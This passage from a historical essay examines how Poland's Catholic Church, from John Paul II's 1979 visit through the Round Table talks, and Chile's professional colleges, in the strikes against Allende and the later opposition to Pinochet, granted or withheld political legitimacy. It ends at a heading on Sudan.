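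The Church still had the autonomy it needed to grant or withhold legitimacy. Tomsky compares it with the Church in Czechoslovakia, where the state paid all the priests, dismissed those who tried to spread the Gospel and got its propaganda into the bishops' pastoral letters. Polish bishops selected and trained their own priests, and Catholics published several independent periodicals, though in small print runs. The Church also had a national standing that the Party could not match. It had preserved Polish identity in the nineteenth century, when foreign empires ruled the country, and by tradition the primate stood in for the king when the throne was empty.

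In the 1970s the Church's independence became useful to workers and dissidents. After the government punished workers for striking against price rises in June 1976, a group of intellectuals founded the Workers' Defence Committee, known as KOR, to pay for the workers' lawyers and support their families. The bishops also defended the workers, though they distrusted KOR, many of whose members came from the secular left. Dissidents of all kinds nevertheless began to meet in church basements, where the police usually hesitated to follow. On 16 October 1978, the cardinals elected the archbishop of Kraków, Karol Wojtyła, as Pope John Paul II.

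### Bargaining over the papal visit

The day after John Paul II's election, the Polish bishops invited him to visit Poland in May 1979 for the 900th anniversary of the death of St Stanislaus. Stanislaus was a bishop of Kraków executed by a king, and Polish Catholics saw him as a symbol of resistance to state abuses. The government refused that date. According to Szumiło (2024), in *Władze państw komunistycznych wobec papieża Jana Pawła II (1978–1981)*, it suggested the 600th anniversary of the Jasna Góra monastery instead, which would have delayed the visit until 1982.

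The two sides settled on 2 to 10 June 1979 for the pope's visit. Edward Gierek, the Party leader since 1970, thought the change would humiliate the pope, who had already announced a May visit. But Majchrzak (2020), in *(Nie)chciany Pielgrzym*, points out that the Church had planned for three days and now had nine. In return, the government kept the pope out of Poznań, Wrocław and the industrial region around Katowice. It also persuaded the Church to move him by helicopter. Stanisław Kania, the Party secretary responsible for religion, told colleagues that this would discourage crowds from gathering along the roads.

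Early in 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, advised Gierek by telephone against letting the pope visit Poland. He suggested that the pope, being a clever man, could announce that he was too ill to travel. When Brezhnev saw that this would not work, he told Gierek to do as he liked, so long as his party did not regret it later. In March Gierek explained to him that the pope was a Polish citizen and that turning him away could provoke a sharp conflict with Polish Catholics. A government with more confidence in its standing could have refused the visit, as Gomułka's had refused Pope Paul VI in 1966. But by 1979 the shops were short of goods, and Gierek had put down workers' protests only three years earlier.

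The Party could not prevent the visit, so it tried to benefit from it by ordering towns on the route to put up banners celebrating 35 years of People's Poland. John Paul II neither openly criticised the regime nor praised it. On Victory Square in Warsaw, where the state usually held its ceremonies, he said that nobody could understand the Polish nation without Christ and that a just Europe needed an independent Poland. He ended by praying for the Holy Spirit to come down and renew the face of the earth, "of this land". The Vatican diplomat Agostino Casaroli remembered that Kania brought him the government's complaints every evening, as quoted in the historian Jan Żaryn's essay for Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, *On the 40th anniversary of the June "revolution of the spirit"*.

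### How many people came

Estimates of the total attendance range from 8 million to 13 million. Porter writes that about 13 million people, a third of the population, attended at least one event. Mazurczak (2025), in *Providential Smart Power*, gives 11 million. Radio Kraków's *40 lat temu Jan Paweł II rozpoczął pierwszą pielgrzymkę do Polski* quotes the historian Andrzej Paczkowski, who reports "cautious estimates" of 8 to 10 million. Nobody could count individuals over nine days of open-air events, and adding up the crowds counts people more than once if they attended more than one Mass.

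The official figures were much lower. For the first day, the interior ministry reported 120,000 to 130,000 people along the pope's route from Warsaw airport, based on a city police report, and 150,000 to 170,000 at the Mass on Victory Square. Radio Kraków considers these numbers almost certainly much too low. Musiał (2020) notes in *Dziewięć dni, które wstrząsnęły Peerelem* that the authorities had picked the square because it could not hold many people, which may partly explain the low figures.

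Such estimates can vary widely, as they did for a Mass in a Warsaw stadium during the pope's second visit, in 1983. The deputy prime minister, Mieczysław Rakowski, wrote in his diary that the government's people put the crowd at 600,000 and the Western press at a million. Majchrzak's article gives 1.5 million. If the estimates for 1979 varied as much, even the figure of 8 million would be uncertain, though 8 million would have been more than a fifth of the population.

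Party officials reported with satisfaction on 10 June that fewer people had come than the bishops expected. They had a motive to say so, since their job had been to keep the numbers down. They had made the Church issue entry cards, which discouraged people who did not get one. According to Szajewska's *Pierwsza pielgrzymka papieża Polaka do Ojczyzny*, the railways in Warsaw stopped selling tickets to Częstochowa, the site of Jasna Góra. Shortly before the visit, the authorities also detained known activists, which made it harder for them to reach places on the pope's route. Majchrzak writes that such detentions lasted 48 hours.

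The officials also congratulated themselves on making the bishops share responsibility for public order, though this probably did them more harm than good. Because the government had signalled that it would not provide much security, Wyszyński set up a Church stewarding service, and 20,000 men volunteered. The police were also present in force, but Poles saw huge crowds behave well under the direction of people the Party had not appointed. Mazurczak writes that the stewards kept working in their parishes and that their organisation later helped opposition groups operate underground.

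### What state television showed

Polish television broadcast much of the visit live, partly because the Party hoped that people would watch at home instead of travelling. Security officers told their informers among the clergy to organise communal viewing with prayers. The camera crews filmed old people and nuns, kept young people out of shot and avoided wide shots that would have shown the size of the crowd. According to the interior ministry's own report, young people made up more than half of those present.

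A viewer could therefore hear the sermon but not see how many others had come to hear it. The Party was trying to let the pope's words through while preventing common knowledge of how many people welcomed them. But the millions who had been there knew how large the crowds were, and about a thousand foreign correspondents were reporting on them. *Pope speaks of mission to uphold Christianity in East* (Press, 1979) reports that Soviet television gave the visit 30 seconds and warned that some Church figures wanted to use it for "anti-state purposes". Polish broadcasts crossed the border, however, and an underground Catholic journal in Lithuania claimed that more than half the republic had been able to see the pope on television.

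### Did the visit lead to Solidarity?

Fourteen months after the visit, strikers in Gdańsk won the right to form Solidarity, the first independent trade union in the Soviet bloc, which soon had ten million members. The British historian Timothy Garton Ash has argued that without the pope there would have been no Solidarity, without Solidarity no change in Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev, and without that change no peaceful revolutions in 1989. Szumiło reports that almost all historians of the subject see the visit as the catalyst for Solidarity. Many scholars who make this case work for Catholic universities or the Institute of National Remembrance, where sympathy for the pope is strong, which weakens their agreement as evidence.

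The strikes of summer 1980 began on 1 July, the same day the government raised the price of some kinds of meat. Workers had also struck over food price rises in December 1970 and June 1976, before there was a Polish pope, so the pope's visit does not explain why strikes broke out in 1980. *Posługa duszpasterska ks. Prałata Hilarego Jastaka podczas strajków* (2009), a study of a priest who ministered to the strikers on the coast, counts about 83,000 strikers in 177 workplaces that July. Most of them wanted more money. Suleja describes in *Sierpień 80* how managers gave in quickly, which encouraged workers at other factories to make their own demands.

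Polish workers could also draw on their own experience. Choma-Jusińska and Dąbrowski's *Polskie lato 1980* counts several dozen stoppages a year during the 1970s. After soldiers shot strikers on the Baltic coast in December 1970, people there had learned to stay inside their factories instead of marching. KOR had spent four years building contacts between intellectuals and workers. Activists in Gdańsk, among them the electrician Lech Wałęsa, had started a small illegal trade union in 1978, before Wojtyła became pope. In 1979 John Paul II visited neither Gdańsk nor Lublin, where the strikes first became serious. This is only weak evidence against his influence, because people travelled to see him, including a delegation from Gdańsk that the interior ministry noticed on Victory Square.

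The pope's 1979 visit can help explain how a wave of local strikes turned so quickly into a national movement. Joining an illegal or barely legal union is safer when many others join, so people had to believe that others would. Several people who saw the pope remembered learning that they would. The KOR activist Zbigniew Romaszewski said of the Mass at Nowy Targ that "you could see how many of us there were", and his wife Zofia thought that people became braver from then on. The sociologist Edmund Wnuk-Lipiński calls the visit a kind of unofficial census. The strikers' symbols had also changed. Wałęsa recalled that protesting workers sang the "Internationale" in the 1970s, whereas in August 1980 they hung the pope's portrait on the shipyard gate and heard Mass inside.

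Almost all of this testimony comes from people who already knew what happened next. Observers at the time noticed less. The Party recorded no political incidents and no attempt by the opposition to exploit the visit. In June 1979 the Moscow correspondent Murarka reported in *Moscow sees danger in a 'political' Pope* that the Russians were embarrassed but "not unduly alarmed". The change may also have begun before the visit. The historian Marcin Zaremba found that the number of Poles who called themselves religious rose sharply between the pope's election and his arrival. A fair conclusion is that without the visit Poland would still have had large strikes in 1980, and probably attempts to found free unions, but a union of ten million members within months would have been much less likely.

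The claim about 1989 is weaker. In December 1981 the regime suppressed Solidarity within days, even though the union had the pope's blessing and more members than the Party. Mazurczak concedes that a Soviet invasion could also have crushed it, and that the peaceful end of communist rule depended on Gorbachev's decision to let the satellite states go their own way. This supports Przeworski's view that Poles could do little with their opposition to the regime until the Soviet threat lifted. Gorbachev wrote in a 1992 article that the changes in Eastern Europe would have been impossible without the pope. But he did not explain how the pope had brought them about, and the article was largely a tribute to a man he admired.

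### Wyszyński's sermon, August 1980

By 20 August 1980 the strike at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk was making no progress and the strikers were tiring. That day in Rome, John Paul II said a prayer in Polish for his country and told his audience that he was united with his countrymen. The strikers played his words over their loudspeakers. According to Grajewski, in *Solidarny. Jan Paweł II wobec Solidarności w latach 1980–1981*, the journalists Marco Politi and Carl Bernstein consider this the turning point because the pope had blessed the strike, which Wyszyński could not and would not have done.

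Wyszyński sympathised with the strikers. On 17 August he said that workers were seeking rights due to the nation. But Gierek then met him privately and warned him of outside intervention. On 26 August, preaching at Jasna Góra, Wyszyński criticised the authorities but also called for calm, responsibility and work, and said that the government could meet the demands in instalments. State television, which did not normally carry religious programmes, broadcast the sermon with cuts. Grajewski and Łatka (2020), in *Kardynał Stefan Wyszyński wobec Solidarności*, agree that the cuts did not change its basic message.

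Many workers took the sermon as an appeal to end the strikes, and some felt that the Church had betrayed them. Defenders of the sermon, such as Przystanek Historia's *Prymas Wyszyński prekursor Solidarności*, point out that Wyszyński also demanded national sovereignty, a bold demand in a Soviet satellite. The strikers stayed in the shipyard. After the sermon the bishops' main council endorsed the right to form free trade unions, and Wyszyński released a letter in which the pope prayed that the bishops would help the nation in its struggle for bread and justice. Strikers copied the letter onto leaflets. On 31 August the government signed an agreement with the strikers.

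Wyszyński, the most respected man in Poland, asked the workers for restraint in a sermon at the height of the crisis, but they carried on. They already had a goal and an organisation, and they could appeal to the pope instead. The sermon would have mattered more if they had relied on Wyszyński to judge whether their cause was just.

In September he explained to the other bishops that he had spoken to the nation, not to the Party or the shipyard workers. He wrote in his diary that a country in Poland's position had to have a party that maintained its link with the Soviet bloc, because otherwise the bloc's forces might invade. He therefore wanted Solidarity to keep to social and economic matters and stay out of politics. Within those limits he could push the government hard. In 1981 he did a great deal to make it register a separate farmers' union, arguing that people had a natural right to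 organise, which the state did not need to grant.

### Glemp's sermon, December 1981

Wyszyński died in May 1981, and Józef Glemp succeeded him and continued his policy. On 4 November Glemp met Wałęsa and General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the new Party leader, to discuss a national accord. *Kościół wobec stanu wojennego* (2025) notes that Jaruzelski had threatened Solidarity with a state of emergency five days earlier. He carried out the threat on the night of 12 December. According to Nawrocki's *Czołgi przeciwko „Solidarności”*, the police interned more than 3,000 people in the first hours.

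In a sermon in Warsaw on 13 December, Glemp said the authorities saw martial law as the lesser evil and the ordinary man would submit if he accepted their reasoning. He said he would beg Poles not to fight each other, barefoot and on his knees if need be. The Church also condemned martial law and the internments, but state radio and television repeated the sermon because his plea for calm was useful to the government. Some workers resisted anyway. Riot police stormed part of the Gdańsk port that night, and the shipyard went on strike again the next day, as Polak describes. On 16 December, police shot dead nine miners at the Wujek colliery in Katowice.

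Whether Glemp was right depends partly on what would have happened if he had called for resistance. Most of Solidarity's leaders were in custody or in hiding, and the army was obeying orders. In June 1979 many soldiers had gone to the pope's Masses out of uniform, despite restrictions on their leave. Most of those conscripts had gone home by 1981, but their successors came from similar Catholic families and still obeyed. No general offered to lead them against Jaruzelski, as Enrile and Ramos later did against Marcos, and it was dangerous for a soldier to refuse orders on his own.

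The danger of invasion was probably smaller than Glemp feared. Soviet Politburo minutes, public since the 1990s, show that the Politburo decided on 10 December 1981 against sending troops. Glemp could not have known this, and given what he knew, a call to resist would have risked many more deaths for a small chance of success. But he could have left out the government's justification when he asked people not to risk their lives. Repeating it gave Jaruzelski a useful quotation to broadcast.

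### Popiełuszko

Many priests did more than their bishops to oppose the regime. Porter writes that the hierarchy repeatedly urged the clergy not to speak out openly against it, while priests sheltered the opposition and preached against communism. The best known was Father Jerzy Popiełuszko, who held monthly Masses for the Homeland at his church in Warsaw. They drew large crowds when Solidarity was illegal and many actors and viewers were boycotting state television. In October 1984 officers of the security service kidnapped and murdered Popiełuszko. The government put them on trial, and so had to admit that its own officers had killed him.

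According to Porter, the murder led Poles to associate Catholicism more closely with the opposition. By the late 1980s most Poles saw the Church as the main home of anti-communist activity, and more of them went to Mass than ever before or since. The bishops, who complained that people came for political reasons, were benefiting from the reputation of priests they had tried to restrain.

By the time of the pope's visit in 1983, some of the regime's own officials had lost faith in it. During the visit a member of the Party's Central Committee built a small altar at home, and senior officials asked for invitations to see the pope, supposedly for relatives. Rakowski wrote in his diary that the minister of justice, Sylwester Zawadzki, came to him after the stadium Mass and called what he had seen a personal defeat. Zawadzki had spent more than forty years in the left-wing movement and now thought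 they had been wasted. The regime survived such private doubts for another six years because they gave no minister reason to think his colleagues were about to act.

### The Round Table

After a new wave of strikes in 1988, the government opened talks with Solidarity. These Round Table talks ran from February to April 1989, and both sides wanted the Church there. The bishops who took part said they were neutral guarantors that each side negotiated in good faith. Porter calls this slightly disingenuous, because the bishops obviously sympathised with Solidarity.

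The bishops' sympathy for Solidarity may have made them more useful as mediators. When a bishop told Solidarity's leaders that the government meant what it said, they could believe him because he had no wish to flatter the communists. The government had reason to expect that the Church would not turn a compromise into an uprising, because the primates had asked for calm in 1980 and 1981, when calling for resistance would have been more popular. The bishops would have found it harder to mediate if they had declared the regime illegitimate in 1981.

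The talks made Solidarity legal again and led to elections on 4 June 1989, in which it could compete for about a third of the seats in the lower house and every seat in the senate. It won all but one of the seats it could compete for. In August Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Catholic editor who had advised the Gdańsk strikers, became prime minister.

The charge that mediation prolonged the regime is strongest for the early 1980s. Glemp's sermon made martial law easier to impose, and the bishops later joined Solidarity in protesting against American economic sanctions, which hurt the government as well as the public. But Jaruzelski had the army and the police, and Moscow was not yet willing to give up control of Poland, so harsher opposition from the Church would probably not have brought him down much sooner. In 1989 the Church helped assure the communists that they could give up power without fearing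 for their lives, and they might have held on longer if it had not.

The Holy See withheld diplomatic recognition from Poland's communist government. In June 1979 John Paul II advised the Polish bishops to wait until the communists wanted diplomatic relations enough to accept all the Church's conditions. The two states established relations in July 1989, a month after the Party lost the election.

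## Chile, 1972-1988: professional colleges against Allende and against Pinochet

Unlike the Polish Church, which owed its standing to its congregations, Chile's professional colleges owed much of theirs to the law. A *colegio profesional* was the official body of a profession such as medicine or engineering, and it represented a small and respected part of the middle class. In 1972 and 1973 most of the colleges joined strikes against Salvador Allende, the elected socialist president. They then supported the military dictatorship that overthrew him on 11 September 1973 and that General Augusto Pinochet came to dominate. In 1986 the president of the doctors' college led a general strike against Pinochet.

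### What a college was

The lawyers' college, created by decree in 1925, was the model for the others. Casals (2018) explains in *Estado, contrarrevolución y autoritarismo en la trayectoria política de la clase media* that the colleges were bodies under public law, which in practice made them almost part of the state. Lawyers had to belong to their college to practise. It policed their ethics and could revoke a member's university degree for serious misconduct. It also inspected prisons, nominated candidates for the Supreme Court and organised legal aid for the poor. Doctors and dentists got their colleges in 1948, and more than a dozen other professions followed. Members who became cabinet ministers still had to answer to their college's tribunal.

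Governments consulted the colleges on policy in their fields, and the colleges stayed out of open politics. They had their own money and leaders, so they were fairly autonomous day to day. But a government could change the statutes that gave them their powers, and their members had grown used to governments listening to them.

### The strikes against Allende

Allende was a doctor who had helped to found the Medical College and had presided over it in the early 1950s. The college welcomed his election in 1970, and the engineers applauded his nationalisation of the copper mines. Serious quarrels began in 1972. Engineers resented losing management posts in state-run firms to workers and political appointees. Doctors blamed the government after a group of peasants attacked a colleague in the southern town of Fresia. Lawyers were angry that two senior officials had done nothing while demonstrators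 invaded the courts in Melipilla to demand the release of peasants accused of occupying land.

In October 1972 Chile's truck owners went on strike over a plan for a state transport company in the remote south. Shopkeepers and business owners joined them, and the professional colleges followed, largely because their members insisted. The lawyers' council received large numbers of letters and telegrams, and several provincial branches stopped work before it had made a decision. The council then joined the strike, citing the "breakdown of the rule of law". Allende asked the Supreme Court whether a body with official duties in the justice system could legally strike, and the court replied that it had no power to rule on the matter. Doctors in Santiago, Valparaíso and Talca stopped work on 22 October, together with nurses and dentists. Three-quarters of the engineers supported their college's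 strike.

The strike ended after Allende made some concessions and brought military commanders into his cabinet. The left-wing press had accused the strikers of taking American money, and Casals notes that declassified documents later proved it true.

Members kept pushing their leaders towards confrontation in 1973. The opposition's list won 92.3% of the vote in the engineers' internal elections. When truck owners struck again in July and the national leaders of the Medical College hesitated to join them, members in Santiago and the provinces censured those leaders and elected what they called a "war board". Many colleges demanded Allende's resignation. On 3 September, at a congress in Concepción, they and other middle-class associations openly asked the armed forces to intervene. The armed forces did so eight days later. In his last speech, given by telephone during the coup, Allende spoke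 bitterly of "class colleges" that defended the advantages of a few.

Strikes by the professions made the country harder to govern, though the officers who carried out the coup might well have acted anyway. Urrutia Barraza (2023) concludes in *Doctors in Dictatorship*, an oral history, that doctors played a significant role in ending Allende's government. The colleges also gave the officers a justification for the coup. Soon afterward, the lawyers' college published a report arguing that Allende's government had become illegal and that Chileans therefore had a right to rebel. Its council noted with satisfaction that several military edicts repeated phrases from its own public statements.

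Institutions that confer legitimacy can turn against elected governments as well as dictators. Chile's professional colleges helped bring down Allende, an elected president, whereas the Philippine bishops condemned Marcos for stealing an election. The colleges represented only their own members, whose politics were far from typical of Chileans. Allende's coalition had won almost half the vote in nationwide municipal elections in April 1971.

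The lawyers' conduct after the coup suggests that many of their leaders would have condemned Allende whatever he had done. But the lawyers did have some real grievances, and their college had been on good terms with Allende as recently as 1971. A citizen could still have reasoned that lawyers know better than most people whether a government is breaking the law.

### Vouching for the junta

Under the military junta, officials of the lawyers' college visited detention centres and reported that proceedings there were normal. The lawyer Eugenio Velasco asked the college's council to press the junta for lists of detainees, but the council settled for vague assurances. When Carmen Hertz reported that a firing squad had shot her husband, the lawyer Carlos Berger, the council wrote to the minister of justice for more information. Some councillors argued that these were times of war and that lawyers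 linked to Marxist parties did not deserve the college's protection. One of them, Pablo Rodríguez, told his colleagues how he had handed over to the military a lawyer who worked for a church human rights committee.

The same body had found the rule of law broken in 1972, when officials failed to protect a provincial court. It tolerated far worse in 1973, which makes its earlier complaints poor evidence, though not necessarily false.

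The colleges also defended the junta abroad. Their confederation wrote a pamphlet, "The Testimony of Chile", had it translated into five languages, printed more than 15,000 copies and asked members to post them to acquaintances in other countries. The Medical College answered critics in the World Medical Association. Delegations toured Europe and the Americas with little success. Students in Madrid protested against a group of Chilean lawyers, and the head of the French bar would not receive them. Foreign audiences had also heard from Chilean exiles and had little reason to treat the delegates as neutral.

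In return, the colleges regained the access to government they had lost under Allende. They advised on reforms, and many of their leaders took official posts. This lasted until around 1975, when Pinochet adopted a drastic free-market programme and left economic policy to a small group of economists. In 1977 the health minister, General Fernando Matthei, told doctors who had complained about pay and the health system that these matters were "not negotiable". The following year the architects' college asked to see a new land-use policy so it could give advice. The housing minister replied that if the architects wanted to know the policy before everyone else, they could get up earlier on the day it was published and buy the official gazette.

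### The reform of 1981

A decree of February 1979 ended the colleges' control of fees and allowed public-sector professionals to work without joining. In January 1981 a second decree turned all the colleges into voluntary trade associations under private law. The colleges lost their jurisdiction over professional ethics to the ordinary courts.

The pro-government magazine Realidad made the case for the change in an editorial, *Colegios Profesionales* (1981). It argued mainly that a guild exists to fight for its members and so cannot also judge them on society's behalf. As an example, it said the journalists' college had done very little to restrain the sensational press. The editorial also accused the colleges of running monopolies. Some had set minimum fees to prevent "unfair competition", which protected members at clients' expense, and journalists had tried to keep people without a journalism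 degree out of the media.

The 1980 constitution said that nobody should have to join an organisation in order to work. Realidad argued that this freedom would mean little if the professional colleges kept their tribunals, because the colleges might use them to punish people who left. Its editorial said that judges could consult experts when they needed technical advice, and it dismissed the fear that the government was breaking society into isolated individuals.

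The editorial was right that minimum fees cost clients money and that a professional tribunal may well be lenient with colleagues. But it treated the courts as an independent alternative, and Chile's courts were not independent at that time, as the cases of doctors involved in torture would show.

Some of the loudest objections came from the regime's own supporters. Rodríguez, who had led a far-right movement against Allende, had already complained in 1979 that the economists wanted to destroy any body that could become "a base of power". Julio Durán, the president of the lawyers' college, asked, "How could we imagine that our own government was going to liquidate us?" He said the colleges represented the educated middle class and had helped cushion the country against revolutionary violence.

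The colleges then consulted their members about the new law. Among journalists, 97.4% rejected it. Of those who voted, 93.5% of the lawyers, 92.8% of the doctors and 88.8% of the engineers sided with their leaders against it. The ballots were about the reform, not Pinochet, so someone who admired him could still vote against the law to keep his profession's privileges.

The elections that followed were a better test of professionals' political views. The colleges had been unable to choose their own officers since the coup, but the 1981 decree required the new associations to hold elections. Opposition candidates, many of them centrist Christian Democrats, won control of 16 of the 21 colleges, according to *Profesionales y su organización*, an unsigned paper by socialist professionals from the mid-1980s. The paper adds that members, even the regime's strongest supporters, stayed once they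 were free to leave. In February 1983 the government cancelled the legal status of the colleges' federation, but the colleges continued to recognise it. Sudan's military rulers later went further and dissolved the independent unions.

The reform by Pinochet's economists therefore took away most of the colleges' powers but gave them more autonomy, which deprived him of a source of support. Before the reform, every doctor had to belong to a college whose leaders the regime could rely on. Afterwards the leaders answered to members who had chosen to join, so the government could less easily dismiss their criticism as the view of a few officials.

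Casals attributes the break to the regime's economic policy, which shut the professions out of government, and to its killings and torture, which turned many professionals against it on moral grounds. He thinks the moral objection could take hold in the colleges only after the regime had excluded them. The order of events supports him. Velasco had raised the question of detainees in 1973, and the discovery in 1978 of the bodies of murdered peasants at Lonquén, near Santiago, had shown how brutal the repression was, but the lawyers' council still did little. The colleges turned against Pinochet only after he had damaged their own interests, which makes their opposition less impressive as a judgment on his rule than it would have been in 1974.

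### The doctors who took part in torture

The Medical College's campaign against torture was harder on its leaders, because it brought them threats and no obvious benefit. The College's new president, Juan Luis González, describes the work in *The Work of the Medical Association of Chile* (1988). In November 1983 the College added a section to its code of ethics that forbade doctors to take part in torture, directly or indirectly. Its ethics department then investigated members whom former prisoners had accused.

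Few of these doctors had beaten anyone, but some in the secret detention centres certified that prisoners were in good health after a superficial examination or none at all. Chilean law required a doctor to examine every detainee on arrival and on release, so a certificate made an illegal detention look lawful to a court. If the doctor did examine the prisoner, interrogators could also use the certificate to judge how much more he could endure. The regime depended on doctors' word to hide what it did to prisoners, even while it ignored their views on health policy.

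The investigations were slow because prisoners had usually worn blindfolds, the signatures on the certificates were mostly illegible, and witnesses were afraid. The 1981 reform had made the courts responsible for enforcing medical ethics, but they accepted the illegible certificates without apparent objection. The College's board complained to the president of the Supreme Court.

The accused had defence counsel, and the College distinguished between degrees of guilt. In its first four cases, it found two doctors guilty of negligence, with extenuating circumstances, and expelled two others who had failed to report injuries and had issued false certificates. *Doctors Expose Medical Role in Torture* (Gonzalez and Rivas, July 1986) reported that the College was investigating five more. González later put the total at 15 doctors and said the College had expelled almost all of them. They were probably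 a small share of those involved, since *Doctors aid torturers* (The Press, 1986) reports that a speaker at an international medical meeting put the number in Chile at more than 80, most of them in the armed forces.

Before 1981, expulsion from the College could have ended a doctor's career. Afterwards membership was no longer required, so an expelled doctor could go on practising, and the College could only declare publicly that he had betrayed his profession. González valued the proceedings mainly because they established proof that doctors took part in torture. He also hoped that publicity would deter others, though it is not known whether it did.

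The College was less thorough about its own past. González and Francisco Rivas, its secretary general, wrote that the military had replaced the elected officers with loyal doctors after the coup. They left out that the members themselves had chosen a "war board" shortly before the coup. They did express shame that Chileans had not fought to prevent the overthrow of their democratic government. Decades later, the College appointed a truth commission on its conduct under the dictatorship. The commission published its findings in *Informe Comisión Verdad y Memoria 1973-1990* (Colegio Médico de Chile, 2023).

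### The Assembly of Civil Society

Mass protests against Pinochet began in May 1983, when the copper miners' union called the first national day of protest during a severe economic crisis. They continued for three years without removing him from power. In early 1986, the government dismissed Dr Vacarezza, who led the Medical College in Santiago, from his hospital post. Doctors in hospitals across the country stopped work for two days in April. *Memorias para construir la paz*, a chronology by the Vicaría de la Solidaridad, the Chilean Church's human rights office, puts absence from work at 95%.

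On 25 March, at a gathering in Vacarezza's honour, González, a Christian Democrat, called for a national assembly to draw up a list of what Chileans wanted from the government. If the government did not respond, a national strike would follow. Gómez Rojas (2016) points out in *La Asamblea de la Civilidad en Concepción y la Asociación Democrática* that opposition politicians had already been discussing such a body since January.

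The Assembly of Civil Society (Asamblea de la Civilidad) met on 26 April, bringing together the professional colleges, trade unions, students, women's groups, residents of poor neighbourhoods, truck owners and shopkeepers. The organisers considered the truck owners and shopkeepers essential because they had led the strikes against Allende. The government and the army already knew that unions and left-wing students opposed them, but they could less easily blame Marxism for a protest that included people who had once called for the coup. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that the leaders represented nearly three million Chileans, in a country of about twelve million. That figure counts everyone in the member organisations, whether or not they agreed with the leaders. *Profesionales y su organización* had warned that most professionals knew little about their leaders' alliance with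 other guilds and thought it had nothing to do with their own concerns.

The Assembly was also useful to the opposition parties, because the Christian Democrats did not want to be seen as allies of the Communists. Gómez Rojas writes that the two parties worked in the same body for the first time in 13 years of dictatorship. A separate committee coordinated the parties, and according to the Communist leader Luis Corvalán, the Christian Democrats accepted it only on condition that it stay strictly secret. Alianza Democrática, the coalition to which the Christian Democrats belonged, publicly gave its full support to the professionals' initiative.

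In April the Asamblea Nacional de Civilidad (1986) drafted a version of its programme, the "Demand of Chile", in which nearly every heading begins with a demand for democracy. Democracy was to guarantee a decent life, end political exclusion, allow a pluralist education and culture, redress injustices, protect human rights and restore the rule of law. Each member organisation could find its own grievance in the list, which made a broad alliance possible but also meant that the government could not satisfy the Assembly by settling any one complaint. On 6 May its leaders took the Demand to the presidential palace and gave Pinochet a month to respond. By the end of June they had set up 28 provincial assemblies and called a strike for 2 and 3 July.

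### The strike of 2 and 3 July 1986

The Asamblea de la Civilidad's leaflet *Paro Nacional de Actividades* gave hour-by-hour instructions. People were to buy food beforehand, stay away from work and keep their children home from school. At noon they were to sing the national anthem in their town's main square, and at two o'clock return to their neighbourhoods. At half past eight in the evening they were to turn out the lights, light candles and bang pots.

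This was a sensible way to coordinate frightened people. Staying home was less dangerous than marching, although people could lose a day's pay or their job. But it did little to show them how many others had joined, since an empty street could mean support for the strike or fear of trouble. The pot-banging solved this problem, because a family in a dark house could hear how many neighbours were taking part, and nobody had to show their face.

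Accounts conflict on how many people joined the strike. On 3 July the pro-government daily La Nación (1986) reported that work and commerce had gone on as usual, though the same front page announced official measures to keep things normal. *2 y 3 de Julio* (1986), published in the opposition magazine Análisis, called the strike the most significant opposition mobilisation since September 1973. Both publications had a stake in how the strike was portrayed, but the authorities' reaction suggests that they took it seriously.

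The Vicaría records many arrests during the two days, as well as deaths and abuses by police and soldiers. An army patrol set fire to two young people, Rodrigo Rojas De Negri and Carmen Gloria Quintana. Rojas died, and Quintana survived with severe burns. The government charged the strike's organisers under the State Security Law, and between 10 and 14 July it detained 18 members of the Assembly, including González and Rivas. They were in jail when their article on torture appeared in the American press. Two days after their release on 18 August, the Assembly held a "Day for Justice". Asamblea de la Civilidad's *Jornada por la Justicia* (1986) announced it with another hourly timetable.

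The strike did not split the armed forces. No senior officer led others to think that the army was about to abandon Pinochet, as Ramos had done with Marcos in Manila less than five months earlier. The Assembly's allies had hoped for such a change. In a statement on the second day of the strike, Alianza Democrática (1986) said that peaceful mobilisation was meant only to show that Chile could not return to democracy without negotiating with the armed forces, and that no other route was possible. At the end of July Mujeres por la Vida (1986), a women's opposition movement, still called for permanent mobilisation and a national strike, but agreed that talks with the armed forces would be necessary.

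Events in August and September made an alliance between the centre and the Communists much harder to sustain. On 11 August the government announced that it had found large arms caches belonging to the Manuel Rodríguez Patriotic Front, a guerrilla group with links to the Communist Party. On 7 September the group ambushed Pinochet's motorcade and killed five of his bodyguards, but he escaped. The government declared a state of siege and closed six opposition magazines. Gunmen abducted and murdered four opponents of the regime.

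### The plebiscite of 1988

The 1980 constitution required a plebiscite, before Pinochet's term ended, on whether the junta's candidate should govern for another eight years. The junta chose Pinochet, and about 56% of voters rejected him on 5 October 1988. An elected president took office in March 1990.

The professions have claimed much of the credit for ending the dictatorship. The Federación de Colegios Profesionales' *Compromiso con los profesionales de Chile*, a manifesto from around 2017, says that the Assembly determined the beginning of the end. The manifesto also asks politicians to restore the colleges' old powers, so the federation had a reason to exaggerate. The regime had put the plebiscite in its timetable six years before the Assembly existed. The Assembly tried to force Pinochet out sooner by paralysing the country, but failed.

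The parties' decision to contest the plebiscite explains more. The decision was difficult because Pinochet had won approval for the constitution in an earlier plebiscite without proper safeguards, and taking part in another might seem to endorse his rules. But during 1987 and 1988 most of the opposition agreed to take part. The parties urged people to register, and more than seven million did. They campaigned together for a No vote, placed observers at the polling stations and ran their own count, much as Namfrel had done in the Philippines.

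Voting in secret also took much less courage than striking. Voters did not need to know that others would join them, and they faced little danger if the ballot really was secret, so private opposition to Pinochet could count even where people distrusted one another. The opposition also needed an honest count, which Matthei helped to secure. He had dismissed the doctors' complaints in 1977 and was by then commander of the air force and a member of the junta. As he arrived at the presidential palace on the night of the vote, he told reporters that he thought the No had won, before the government had admitted it. His statement would have made it much harder for the other commanders to deny the result.

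The Assembly did contribute something. Casals thinks the professions' demand for a state open to organised civil society influenced the moderate alliance that fought the plebiscite. Christian Democrats and socialists had also gained practice in working together. But that alliance excluded the Communists, so it was not simply a continuation of the Assembly. The Assembly's failure may have helped most, because the strike showed that even doctors, truck owners and trade unions acting together could not make the army give way. Politicians who already preferred the ballot could then point out that the alternative had been tried and had failed.

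The colleges did not regain their former position when democracy returned. A constitutional reform in 2005 let them judge the ethics of their own members again, but they still have no jurisdiction over professionals who are not members.

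## Sudan, 1964-2023: doctors, lawyers and journalists organise uprisings

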